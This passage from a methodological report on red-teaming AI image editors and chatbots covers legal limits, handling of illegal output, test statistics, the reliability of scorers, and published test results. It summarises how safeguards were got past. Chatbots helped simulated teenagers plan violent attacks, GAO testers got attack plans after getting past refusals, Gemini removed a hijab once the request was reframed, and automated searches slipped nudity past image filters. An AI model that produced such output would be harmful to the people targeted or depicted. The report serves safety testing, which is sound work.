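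**Leaving CSAM to authorised bodies.** Only a body with legal authority can test the whole feature for CSAM and count the failures. A body that lawfully holds known abuse images could also run a company's filter on them and return only the scores, so that the company never handled the material. But the public has to trust results it cannot check, and each test covers only the version in use that day.

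For fraud and violence, substitution is easier because the output is usually text. Testers can use invented banks, victims and places, and must never send the results to a real target. They can also stop once an answer is clearly usable, without asking for the remaining details.

### When illegal material appears unexpectedly

A lawful test can still produce an illegal image. A request about an adult may return someone who looks 14. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* recommends having reporting protocols in place, and a team needs to agree on its protocol with a lawyer before sending the first request. The main steps are these:

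1. Stop. Close the image and pause any automated requests. Do not repeat the request to confirm the result.
2. Do not copy, download, photograph or forward the image, even to a colleague, the provider or a lawyer.
3. Report it to the competent body. In the UK this is the police or the Internet Watch Foundation, in the United States the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children or the police, and in EU countries the police or the national hotline. Give the web address, account and time, and ask what to do about any copy the system has already saved.
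4. Record the event in words: the time, surface, account and product version, who saw the image, and the report's reference number. Store the wording of the request separately, where only a few named people can read it.

The rule against repeating the request matters legally as well as ethically. The English courts have held that making an indecent image requires a deliberate act by someone who knows the image is, or is likely to be, indecent and of a child. Someone surprised by a first result has a good answer to that charge, but loses it by sending the same request again. The courts also treat downloading an image as making it, so taking a screenshot as evidence can be a separate offence.

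Automated tests need particular care because the software often saves every result. The team should set the software to stop when a classifier flags a possible child in a sexual image, and to keep results out of shared folders and automatic backups. If a copy exists anyway, the team should block access to it and follow the authority's instructions.

Under these rules, the tester doesn't have the picture as proof, so the provider may deny that the failure happened. The tester can still tell the provider when it happened and on which account, and the provider can check its own logs. The event also belongs in the published results as a failure, described without the image or the prompt that produced it.

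### Consent, and terms that forbid testing

Volunteers must consent to the specific test, not only to the use of their photograph. They need to know that testers will ask for sexualised versions of it, which products will receive it, who will see the results and when the team will delete them. They must also be free to refuse, which is difficult for an employee whose manager runs the test. If a volunteer withdraws, the team can delete the images and keep the scores.

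When Grok replies in a public thread, a successful test publishes an intimate image of the volunteer. Strangers can copy it before anyone deletes it, so no one can promise the volunteer that it will disappear. A team should normally test images of real people on private surfaces and use synthetic adults on public ones, although the two sets of results will not be fully comparable. Even on a private surface, the provider may keep the photograph or use it for training, so the team should check the data settings first.

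A test can be lawful and still break a platform's terms, which may forbid sexual content, automated requests or attempts to get round safeguards. The usual penalty is losing the account, but xAI has sued users it accused of nudifying real people. A company might not tell a researcher's account from theirs. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection.

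A tester can ask the company for written permission and a promise not to suspend the account or sue. The promise does not protect the tester from prosecution, because a company cannot waive the criminal law. Asking also warns the company about the test, and it could then treat the named account more strictly than others. An independent group may reasonably decide to test without permission, but it should take legal advice first, make few requests and avoid using other users' photographs.

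### Protecting the people who look

Testers, and the annotators who label the results, may spend days looking at sexual abuse and violence. The simplest protection is to show them fewer images. Suppose a test produces 2,000 results and two people score each one, for a total of 4,000 viewings. If software can reliably set aside 1,500 plain refusals, only 1,000 viewings remain.

Annotators can start with small, blurred or black-and-white versions and enlarge only what they need to see. But blurring can hide whether fabric is sheer or opaque, and a legal label depends on that difference. Annotators also need short shifts, access to counselling, and the right to stop without losing pay. The same terms should cover contractors, who may be reluctant to complain if they depend on the next assignment. Volunteers should see the edited pictures of themselves only if they ask to.

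## Designing the test and reading its numbers

Once a team knows what it may lawfully do, it has to design a test whose result can support a conclusion. Official guidance covers this only indirectly. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government AI bodies, excludes safeguard testing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, announces a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. Much of the general advice still applies to a photo editor or a chat assistant on a social network.

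### The claim and its limits

The team should first write down a claim that the test could prove wrong, such as "on a free account in the UK, the photo editor undresses an adult in fewer than 1 per cent of plain requests in English". "The photo editor is safe" is too vague to test. The wording of the claim also determines how large the test must be. Sixty requests could refute the example claim but could not confirm it, because a feature with a true failure rate of nearly 5 per cent has a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 60.

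Next, the team lists the surfaces, account types, countries and languages that the claim covers. Four surfaces, two account types, three countries and two languages make 48 combinations, and 60 requests for each would come to 2,880, more than most teams can run. Spreading 60 requests across all 48 would be worse than testing one combination properly, because each would get only one or two requests. The statistical software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A sensible compromise is to test one combination thoroughly, along with a few others chosen for a specific risk, such as a surface that publishes automatically. The conclusion then applies only to the combinations tested.

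### Writing the requests

The test should include plain, persistent and adversarial requests. Plain requests are what someone with no special skill would type, so they test whether the feature withstands foreseeable misuse. Persistent requests imitate a user who rewords the request after a refusal or approaches the result through several edits. Adversarial requests test whether the safeguards withstand techniques meant to defeat them.

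Plain and adversarial requests need separate failure rates because a combined rate depends on the mix of requests in the test. Suppose a feature fails on 2 per cent of plain requests and 40 per cent of adversarial ones. Its overall failure rate would be 21 per cent in a test with equal numbers of both, but 5.8 per cent in a test with nine plain requests for every adversarial one.

Each request must also ask for something that the scoring rules forbid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined prompts that an earlier study had treated as harmful. Of ten prompts about political activities, one asked for something that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. The earlier study had counted answers to such prompts as successful attacks. Two people should therefore check every request against the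 rules before the team sends any.

Harmless controls show whether the feature was working. For a photo editor, a control might ask to change the colour of a coat in the same photograph. If the feature refuses that too, it may have refused the forbidden edit because of an outage or a block on all pictures of people. Leng and colleagues used this method to explain the garbled images that made older-style image generators look safe. They rewrote 50 unsafe prompts as innocent ones. One model returned garbled images for 80 per cent of the unsafe prompts and 75.5 per cent of the innocent ones, so the unsafe words were not the main cause.

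Testers also need evidence that their requests can reveal a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a system known to produce the forbidden output. If the requests rarely work there, their failure on the platform's feature is weak evidence of safety. Kaur works at a security company, which has an interest in more testing, but positive controls are standard in laboratory science.

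Testers normally try out wordings before the main test. NAAIMES advises keeping these practice wordings entirely separate from those used for the reported result. If a team tries 200 wordings, keeps the 20 that worked and then reports how often those 20 work, the reported rate reflects how the team selected them.

### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

The team should write its scoring rules, number of requests, main calculation and pass mark in a dated document before the test starts. This is called preregistration, and it prevents the team from moving the pass mark once it knows the result. The document can be public while the requests stay private. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) withholds most of its prompts because developers could otherwise train their models to pass that particular test.

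For images, the score sheet needs one field for the words the feature returned and another for whether the picture was forbidden, acceptable, damaged or missing. Testers should not count damaged pictures or technical errors as successful safeguards, and they must state in the scoring rules whether these results stay in the total.

For text, partial answers are the difficult cases to score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a five-point scale from explicit refusal to full compliance and counted everything from partial compliance upwards as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. This rule measures willingness to help, so it will probably give a higher failure rate than one that counts only usable answers.

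The rules should also cover exclusions. Contreras used a second AI model to look for prompts that the automatic scorer had judged inconsistently, and then dropped 24 of the 250 prompts. The paper lists them so readers can judge the decision. But dropping prompts after scoring can raise or lower the failure rate, so a team that does this should report the rate with and without them.

### Running the test

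Each request should start in a new conversation unless the test concerns persistence, because earlier messages can affect the answer. The team should mix forbidden requests and controls in random order. If it sends all the controls on Monday and all the forbidden requests on Tuesday, it could mistake the effect of an overnight update for a safeguard.

The same request can succeed once and fail the next time, because a generative model's output is partly random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt only once put 7.6 per cent of prompts in the wrong category, and it recommends at least three attempts per prompt. It also found that answers varied less at the least random setting, which users of a built-in feature usually cannot select.

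For every attempt, the team records the time, surface, account, country, language, exact request, output and any version number displayed, subject to the rules on illegal material. Many platforms do not show which model is running. The team can partly make up for this by repeating a small fixed set of requests at the start, middle and end of the test, since a sudden change in the answers suggests that the company has altered something.

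The platform may also change how it treats the tester's account during the test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because harmful queries frequently led to account suspensions. An account may face stricter checks after several blocked requests, in which case the attempts are no longer independent. The team should record every warning and suspension and report the requests it could not send.

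### What 12 failures in 60 requests mean

Suppose the team sends 60 plain requests, each with its own wording and photograph, and gets 12 forbidden images, a failure rate of 20 per cent. Another 60 requests of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different rate, so the result needs a confidence interval. The method for calculating a 95 per cent interval produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests.

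The Wilson interval suits this kind of data. If p is the observed rate, n the number of independent requests and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 failures in 60 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson method) for the failure rate is about 12 to 32 per cent. The team can reject a company's claim that the rate is below 1 per cent, but it cannot tell whether the feature fails 15 or 30 per cent of the time.

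The simpler interval in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar range here, 10 to 30 per cent. But *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that this interval shrinks to zero width when the observed rate is 0 or 100 per cent. A team with no failures in 20 requests would appear to have proved perfect safety. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, and Arawjo's simulations also support Wilson intervals for a single pass-or-fail rate.

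The interval accounts only for random variation in which requests the team sent. It does not correct for an unrepresentative set of requests, scoring mistakes or untested surfaces.

### What no failures mean

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a true rate of 1 per cent and 300 requests, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. Seeing no failures in 300 requests therefore rules out only true rates above about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of requests.

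Kaur calculated how often a feature with a given true failure rate would pass tests of different sizes without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 250 requests | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A few hundred requests are enough to detect a common failure but will probably miss a rare one. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests, a team would need almost 30,000 requests. For the most serious harms, a test of ordinary size that finds no failures should therefore count as weak evidence, and the provider needs other evidence for its claim, such as results for individual safeguards.

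### One attempt or many

Trying each request once estimates how often a casual user succeeds, while repeating it estimates how often a persistent user succeeds at least once. A 1 per cent chance of success per attempt becomes a 63 per cent chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts. Both numbers describe the same feature, so a company could quote the lower one and its critics the higher one.

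Chouldechova and colleagues show how the number of attempts at each prompt can distort comparisons. In one earlier study, a new attack method succeeded on 89 per cent of prompts and an established one on 31 per cent, but the new method had 392 attempts at each prompt, while the established one was scored on a single response. In another study, the best specialised attack on an open language model had an 88 per cent success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that study's plain prompts to the same model 50 times each, with its randomness set high, and 83 per cent worked at least once. Their scorer was not identical to the earlier study's, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but repeated attempts may explain most of the specialised attack's apparent advantage.

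The 63 per cent figure also depends on every request having the same chance of success. Suppose 100 different requests have an average success rate of 1 per cent per attempt. If each has a 1 per cent chance, about 63 of them will have worked at least once after 100 attempts at each. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, only that one will have worked. Testers can distinguish these cases only by repeating each request. The cases need different repairs, because in the second the company has one specific weakness to fix.

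### Why repeats do not enlarge the sample

Repeating the same requests is no substitute for testing new ones. Suppose the 60 attempts were 10 requests sent six times each, and two of the requests worked every time while the other eight never did. The count is still 12 in 60, but an estimate of how often other requests would work should use 2 in 10, which widens the interval from 12–32 per cent to 6–51 per cent.

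NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* also distinguishes between performance on a fixed set of questions and performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the same requests makes the estimate for the fixed set more precise, but a team mainly needs more distinct requests to learn how the tool will respond to others that users might write.

Variants of a single request are only partly independent. Statisticians approximate the equivalent number of independent requests by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants in each family and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With 60 requests in six families of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the test gives about as much information as 32 independent requests. Kaur warns that this is a rough guide and recommends calculating the final interval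 with a model that represents the grouping directly.

When an expert adapts each message to the last answer, the whole conversation is one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages. An independent repeat would start again with another person. Kaur's example of an unclear unit is a model card in which Anthropic reported harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

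### People as scorers

Two people should score each result without seeing each other's scores or, where possible, knowing which surface or version produced it. A third person settles disagreements, and the team keeps the original scores.

The share of results on which two scorers agree can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose each scorer flags 20 of the same 1,000 images as forbidden, but they never flag the same image. They agree on 960 images, or 96 per cent, but not on any failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement using the formula (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Here it is slightly below zero. But kappa can also be hard to interpret when one answer dominates, which is why *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports plain percentages instead. The clearest solution is to publish the full counts, including how many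 results both scorers flagged and how many only one did.

People also disagree about safety labels more often than a reader would guess from a single failure rate. In *Intent Laundering*, pairs of human experts agreed on the label for an average of 82 per cent of 100 text responses. When disagreement is that common, the team should check its written rules first, because two careful people may be applying different definitions.

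### Models as scorers

A large test may produce more results than people can reasonably review, so many teams use an AI model to score them. The evidence on its reliability is mixed. The model scorer in *Intent Laundering* matched the experts' majority verdict 90 per cent of the time. Contreras had one person check 226 responses without seeing the automatic scores. That person agreed with about 89 per cent of the model's unsafe ratings, and the model flagged 91 per cent of the responses the person considered unsafe.

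*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four widely used scorers did little better than chance on average across 6,642 human-labelled responses to adversarial prompts. Several scorers sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding more scorers does not guarantee a better verdict.

The difference probably comes partly from the choice of responses. *Intent Laundering* sampled responses at random, which includes easy cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* asked people to label only responses that another automatic scorer had already flagged as harmful, which removes most of the obvious refusals. Its result is a strong reason for a person to check what model scorers flag, but it doesn't mean that the scorers are useless on a whole test. All three studies scored text, so a team testing an image editor has to validate its scorer on images.

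Scoring errors shift the measured failure rate predictably. If a scorer catches a share s of true failures and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable results, a true failure rate t appears as st + f(1 − t). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail 50 per cent of the time and the scorer is 80 per cent accurate on each. The systems' measured failure rates are 60 and 46 per cent because the scorer makes different kinds of mistakes on their outputs.

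False alarms distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation. Suppose 1,000 results include 10 true failures, and a scorer catches 90 per cent of failures but wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable results. It will flag 9 true failures and about 20 acceptable results, so the measured rate is 2.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Repeated attempts also make a false alarm more likely. With the same 2 per cent error, 100 attempts at a feature that never fails have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one.

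*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that reverses the calculation. The corrected rate is (m − f)/(s − f), where m is the measured rate. In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) gives back 1 per cent. But the team has to estimate f from human-labelled results. An estimate of 1 per cent instead of 2 raises the corrected rate to 2.1 per cent, and an estimate of 3 per cent makes it negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the scorer is weak.

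When failures are rare, it is safer for people to check every flagged result and a random sample of the rest. The sample must be large enough to be informative. If the scorer passes 970 results and people find no failures in a random 100 of them, as many as 27 of the 970 could still be failures. If the scorer flags nothing, no formula can correct for what it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automatic check that found only about a fifth of the defects in a commercial AI system, and concluded that a near-zero rate from such a check is almost no evidence of the true rate.

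When failures are more common, a team can combine the model's scores with human scores. Suppose a model flags 15 per cent of all results. In a random sample that people also scored, the model flagged 14 per cent and the people 10 per cent. The simplest combined estimate adds the difference between the model's two rates to the human rate, which gives 11 per cent. Arawjo recommends a refined version called prediction-powered inference, which gives the model's scores less weight when they are poor. This step is still needed when the model's agreement with people is high, because in Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement reduced false findings but did not eliminate them.

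### Faults to look for in a published test

The easiest fault to spot in a test report is that it doesn't say how many requests the testers sent. A dozen shocking images show that the failure can happen, which may be reason enough to demand a fix, but readers can't calculate a failure rate without the total.

Readers should also compare the headline with the method. If the headline names the whole product but the testers used only its website, the result may not apply to public replies or the phone app. This matters especially when the testers report that the product is safe, because users need only one part of it that produces criminal content.

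A feature may return a refusal message along with the forbidden picture. If a report says that a program classified "responses" but doesn't mention opening the images, the program may have counted such cases as refusals. A feature can also say it has made the requested image but return a harmless one or none at all.

When a company announces a patch after bad publicity, the announcement shows only what the company intends until somebody repeats the test, though news reports may treat the problem as solved. The new test should use the original requests, fresh variants and the harmless controls, because a patch may block only the exact published wording, or it may block nearly every edit, including harmless ones. The test also has to be large enough to detect a change. By the formula behind Kaur's figures, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20 to 10 per cent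 requires about 155 requests before the patch and 155 after it. With 60 each time, the team would miss the fall more often than not. For a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent, Kaur calculates about 3,700 each time.

Undated test results may describe a model that no longer exists. Models can also change during a test that lasts several weeks, or between a test of one product in January and a test of another in June. Unless the report gives the model versions or the testers repeated a fixed set of requests, a reader cannot tell whether the two products differ or the technology changed in between.

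### A template for the result

Kaur proposes a reporting form with more than 20 fields, including the unit of each trial, exact counts and the wider interval needed when prompts are related. A shorter form is enough for most tests of a built-in feature. The entries below describe an invented test of a photo editor.

| Part | Field | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| What was tested | Claim | The editor undresses an adult in fewer than 1% of plain requests |
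| | Feature and access | Photo editor in the phone app; free accounts; UK; English |
| | Date and version | 3–5 March; app version recorded; model version not shown; fixed requests gave stable answers |
| | Requests | 60 plain requests with different wordings and 60 different synthetic adults, three attempts each; 60 harmless edits |
| | Scoring | Rules dated 20 February; two people scored independently, as if each person were real and had not consented |
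| What was found | First attempt | 12 of 60 produced a forbidden image: 20%, 95% interval 12–32% |
| | Within three attempts | 17 of 60 produced at least one: 28%, interval 19–41% |
| | Controls | 56 of 60 harmless edits worked, 3 were refused and 1 was damaged |
| | Scorer agreement | Same verdict on 174 of 180 results; both flagged 35 and only one flagged 6 |
| | Missing attempts | None; no exclusions or suspensions |
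| | Conclusion | The result contradicts the claim for this surface and account type |
| What remains unknown | Other access | Public replies, the website, paid accounts, other countries and languages |
| | Other requests | Adversarial wording and edits in several steps |
| | Other subjects | Photographs of real people, which the editor may treat differently; sexual images of children, which the team could not lawfully test |
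| | Actual use | How often users make such requests and what they receive |
| | Later versions | Whether the result still holds after 5 March |

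## What tests by prompting have found

Few of the tests published in 2025 and 2026 report every item in that template. Most come from campaign groups, journalists and security companies, and several give striking examples without saying how many requests the testers sent. The evidence is best on help with violence, because one team tested ten products with the same scenarios.

### Help with planning violence

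The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online harm, ran that comparison with CNN in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys opened accounts. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika in 18 scenarios, which included school shootings, religious bombings and assassinations. The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* reports that each simulated user first showed clear signs of mental distress, then asked about past attacks, and finally asked about targets and weapons.

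In this design, the earlier messages suggest why the user is making the final request. A request for a map of a school would be innocent without them. CCDH's slides, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), list the kinds of actionable information the chatbots gave, such as where to buy weapons near a particular place and which weapons would do the most harm.

Eight of the ten products helped in more than half of their responses, and the other two, Claude and My AI, refused more than half the time. Perplexity helped most often, in 100 per cent of its responses, followed by Meta AI at 97 per cent, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Claude was the only product that consistently discouraged the user from violence, doing so in 76 per cent of its responses.

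Meta AI and My AI are both built into social apps, so being a built-in feature does not explain Meta AI's result. My AI's result is good only by comparison, since it refused slightly more than half of such requests but still helped with many of them.

Gizmodo took the findings seriously but called them "limited in their scope and statistical rigor". The published percentages are consistent with 72 scored responses per product, four for each scenario. Responses within a scenario are related, so a stricter calculation would count each scenario only once, leaving 18 trials per product. The 95 per cent interval for Meta AI would still start at about 78 per cent, while the interval for a product that helped exactly half the time would end at about 71 per cent. The gap between Meta AI and My AI is therefore too large to explain by chance. The criticism of scope is harder to answer, because every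 account had a similar persona and an adult might get different responses.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether a determined user could get a workable attack plan from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT or Gemini, the four most-used platforms in April 2026 (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a vehicle bomb and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

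All four platforms responded with safeguards, such as refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. GAO's staff got past them every time with common techniques, and each platform took less than 12 hours to generate a plan. The plans included specific targets and methods, and GAO then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check that the information was viable. Officials from the four companies generally replied that they would continue to improve safety.

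GAO's check on usefulness is much stronger than a scorer's judgement that an answer looks helpful. But GAO tested each platform in only one scenario and identified the platforms only by letter, so its report doesn't give a failure rate or a ranking. GAO's test also measured something different from CCDH's. Claude refused most of the simulated teenagers but produced attack information for testers who worked round its refusals, and the same safeguards could produce both results.

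Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies counter terrorist use of their services, published another comparison in October 2026. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five AI models failed the organization's safety test. That figure depends on the pass mark and on which models the testers included, and it doesn't account for how many people use each model.

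### Altered pictures of people

In December 2025, WIRED reported that Gemini and ChatGPT had turned pictures of clothed women into realistic bikini images in response to plain requests. Google replied that its policies prohibit sexually explicit content. OpenAI said that its rules forbid altering someone's likeness without consent, though it had relaxed some limits on adult bodies in non-sexual settings. The edit therefore broke OpenAI's stated rules but arguably not Google's, and it was probably lawful in most jurisdictions.

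In 2026, after a French member of parliament posted an altered picture of a Muslim woman without her hijab, the Guardian tested whether chatbots would remove a hijab from an AI-generated image of a woman. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini Removed a Hijab From an AI-Generated Image* (2026) describes the test. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab on request. Gemini at first replied that it could not alter someone's appearance without their consent, but it produced an image without the hijab when the newspaper framed the request differently. Claude, which has no image editor, replied that it would not make the edit. All four companies declined to comment.

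Removing a hijab can humiliate the person shown, but hair is not an intimate part under any definition used by the EU, England or the United States, so the result is harmful but lawful. Gemini's change of answer is still a safeguard failure, because the second request led to the same exposure that Gemini had just refused for lack of consent.

Dedicated nudification sites went much further. Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz audited the ten most popular ones as the EU ban took effect. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that most of the biggest sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries. *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the researchers uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight of the ten removed items of clothing, and six fully undressed her without payment. The only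 safeguard the researchers found was a box for users to tick to confirm consent.

AI Forensics, a European watchdog, tested nine leading image tools that outside developers had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Seven undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Only 3 per cent of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger group than those nine.

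WIRED and the Guardian reported no nude images from the mainstream products. This is weak evidence of safety, because both tests were small and neither was designed to estimate how often the products generate nudity. It does suggest that they had some safeguard that the nudification sites lacked.

Safeguards can also fail when the user supplies no photograph. In June 2026 the BBC reported a test by Mindgard, a British company that specialises in finding ways round AI safeguards. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.4. Small changes to a widely known prompt produced sexualised and violent images, some of which showed severe injuries or hinted at sexual crimes. The prompt did not ask for this content directly, so a filter that checks only the request would have had little to detect.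 OpenAI's rules forbid sexual violence and, with exceptions for purposes such as education and news, excessive gore. The reports of Mindgard's test give no failure rate.

### What the 3 to 13 per cent rates count

Reports that red-teamers get past the filters of leading image models 3 to 13 per cent of the time come from *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026). The team, from the company White Circle, tested mainly OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, using software that searches for general strategies and then applies the most successful ones to new scenes.

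The software requested three images for each prompt, and the percentages are the shares of prompts that produced at least one explicit violation. People checked the positives. If the three attempts were independent, a rate of 13 per cent per prompt would mean about 4.5 per cent per image, and 3 per cent would mean about 1 per cent.

These rates also don't describe ordinary users. The search for strategies could use up to 2,500 images per run, and the software then wrote the scored prompts using the five best. Someone typing a plain request would presumably succeed less often. The team also accessed the models through programming interfaces, and a consumer product built on the same model may have different filters.

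The main category was female nudity, which all the tested services prohibit. The prompts were text only. An image of an imaginary adult would therefore usually count as a breach of the platform's rules. The rates do not measure how often these models undress real people or produce CSAM.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also show how much a scorer can inflate a result. They reran an earlier attack method on DALL·E 3 and scored it with the same kind of nudity detector as the earlier study, which counted 17 of 33 prompts as successes. Their own scorer, calibrated against human labels, found violations in 3 of 990 images. Another widely used scorer, InternVL2, caught most real violations on DALL·E 3, but about two thirds of the images it flagged were false alarms.

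The researchers' own labels are open to question because the annotators came from the research team and agreed only moderately on nudity, with a kappa of 0.46 to 0.57. They agreed less on violence, hate and self-harm, so the team used nudity for its main comparison between methods.

### Fraud and phishing

Few tests measure whether people fall for the scam messages that chatbots write. In 2025 Reuters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, asked six chatbots (Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) for phishing emails aimed at older people. They then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked on a link.

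The 11 per cent measures how people responded to the emails, not how often the chatbots agreed to write them. Five of the nine emails drew clicks: two written by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. This shows that a built-in feature on a social network wrote messages good enough to deceive someone, but nine emails are too few to show that Meta AI writes better scams than ChatGPT.

Contreras's 2025 test was wider but shallower, giving 20 language models 25 prompts for each of ten policies, one of which covered phishing, scams and fraud. Across all ten policies, the models' average share of safe answers ranged from 52.4 to 86.2 per cent.

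The weakest category was privacy and impersonation, where an average of 24.3 per cent of answers were safe. Impersonation is central to many frauds, but models also lost marks in this category for inventing personal details, so an unsafe answer was not necessarily a usable scam. Each category had about 25 prompts, so a single answer changes a model's score by about four percentage points. Contreras tested models rather than the products built on them, and works for the company that sells the testing tool.

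### Sexual conversation with minors

Testers usually study this risk with accounts that give a teenager's age. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, told the US Senate in September 2025 that the organisation had tested leading platforms with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, using accounts modelled on teenagers (Torney, 2025). The tests covered sexual content, self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous advice. Torney called the results "alarming" and said the products failed basic safety tests.

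The most detailed reporting on a built-in feature is the Wall Street Journal's April 2025 account of hundreds of test conversations with chatbots on Meta's platforms. Some of the chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, the Journal reported. Meta called the tests manufactured but said it had taken further measures.

That August, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child but prohibited descriptions of sexual acts. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A tester who scored a chatbot against those rules would have marked some romantic conversations with children as acceptable.

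The word "criminal" describes these conversations poorly. In England, an adult commits an offence by sending sexual messages to a child for sexual gratification, but software has no such purpose. Testers should normally record the conversations as harmful or against the rules, unless the text itself is illegal where they work.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table separates the products by type. "Assists a crime" means the output could help a user who intended to carry out the act.

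| Type of product | Product and test | Result | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in feature | Meta AI: violence (CCDH and CNN) | Helped in 97% of responses | Assists a crime |
| Built-in feature | Snapchat's My AI: violence (CCDH and CNN) | Refused more than half | Assists a crime |
| Built-in feature | Meta AI: phishing (Reuters and Heiding) | Two of its emails drew clicks | Assists a crime |
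| Built-in feature | Meta's chatbots: sexual role-play with minors (Wall Street Journal) | Happened; no failure rate | Harmful |
| Stand-alone chatbot | Perplexity: violence (CCDH and CNN) | Helped in 100% of responses | Assists a crime |
| Stand-alone chatbot | Claude: violence (CCDH and CNN) | Refused more than half | Assists a crime |
| Stand-alone chatbot | Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini: attack plans (GAO) | All four, after testers got past safeguards | Assists a crime |
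| Stand-alone chatbot | ChatGPT, Gemini: bikini edits (WIRED) | Both made them | Harmful; against OpenAI's rules |
| Stand-alone chatbot | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini: hijab removal (Guardian) | All three, Gemini after a refusal | Harmful but lawful |
| Stand-alone chatbot | ChatGPT: violent and sexualised images (Mindgard) | Happened; no failure rate | Against the rules |
| Image model | Leading OpenAI and Google models: mainly nudity (Kharlapenko and colleagues) | 3–13% of prompts | Against the rules |
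| Nudification site | Ten sites: undressing (Mantzarlis and Shultz) | Six fully undressed the image for free | Criminal in England if the person is real and did not consent |

The rates in the results column can't be compared directly, so Perplexity is not necessarily eight times as dangerous as an image model with a 13 per cent rate. Perplexity's figure is a share of responses in escalating conversations, while the image figure is a share of prompts that each had three chances to succeed. The effort also differed, since the simulated teenagers had no special skill, whereas GAO's staff used known techniques to get round refusals.

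Even studies of the same kind of product may have tested it under different conditions. Leng and colleagues, for instance, switched off the external filters, so their rates are for the models alone, not for products with all their safeguards.

Comparisons within a study are more credible if the products were tested on the same scenarios in the same period and scored by the same scorers. The best-supported difference in this group is that Meta AI and Perplexity nearly always helped with violence, while Claude and My AI usually refused. The hijab test used only one picture, so Gemini's initial refusal does not show that it is generally stricter than ChatGPT.

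### Tests repeated after a change

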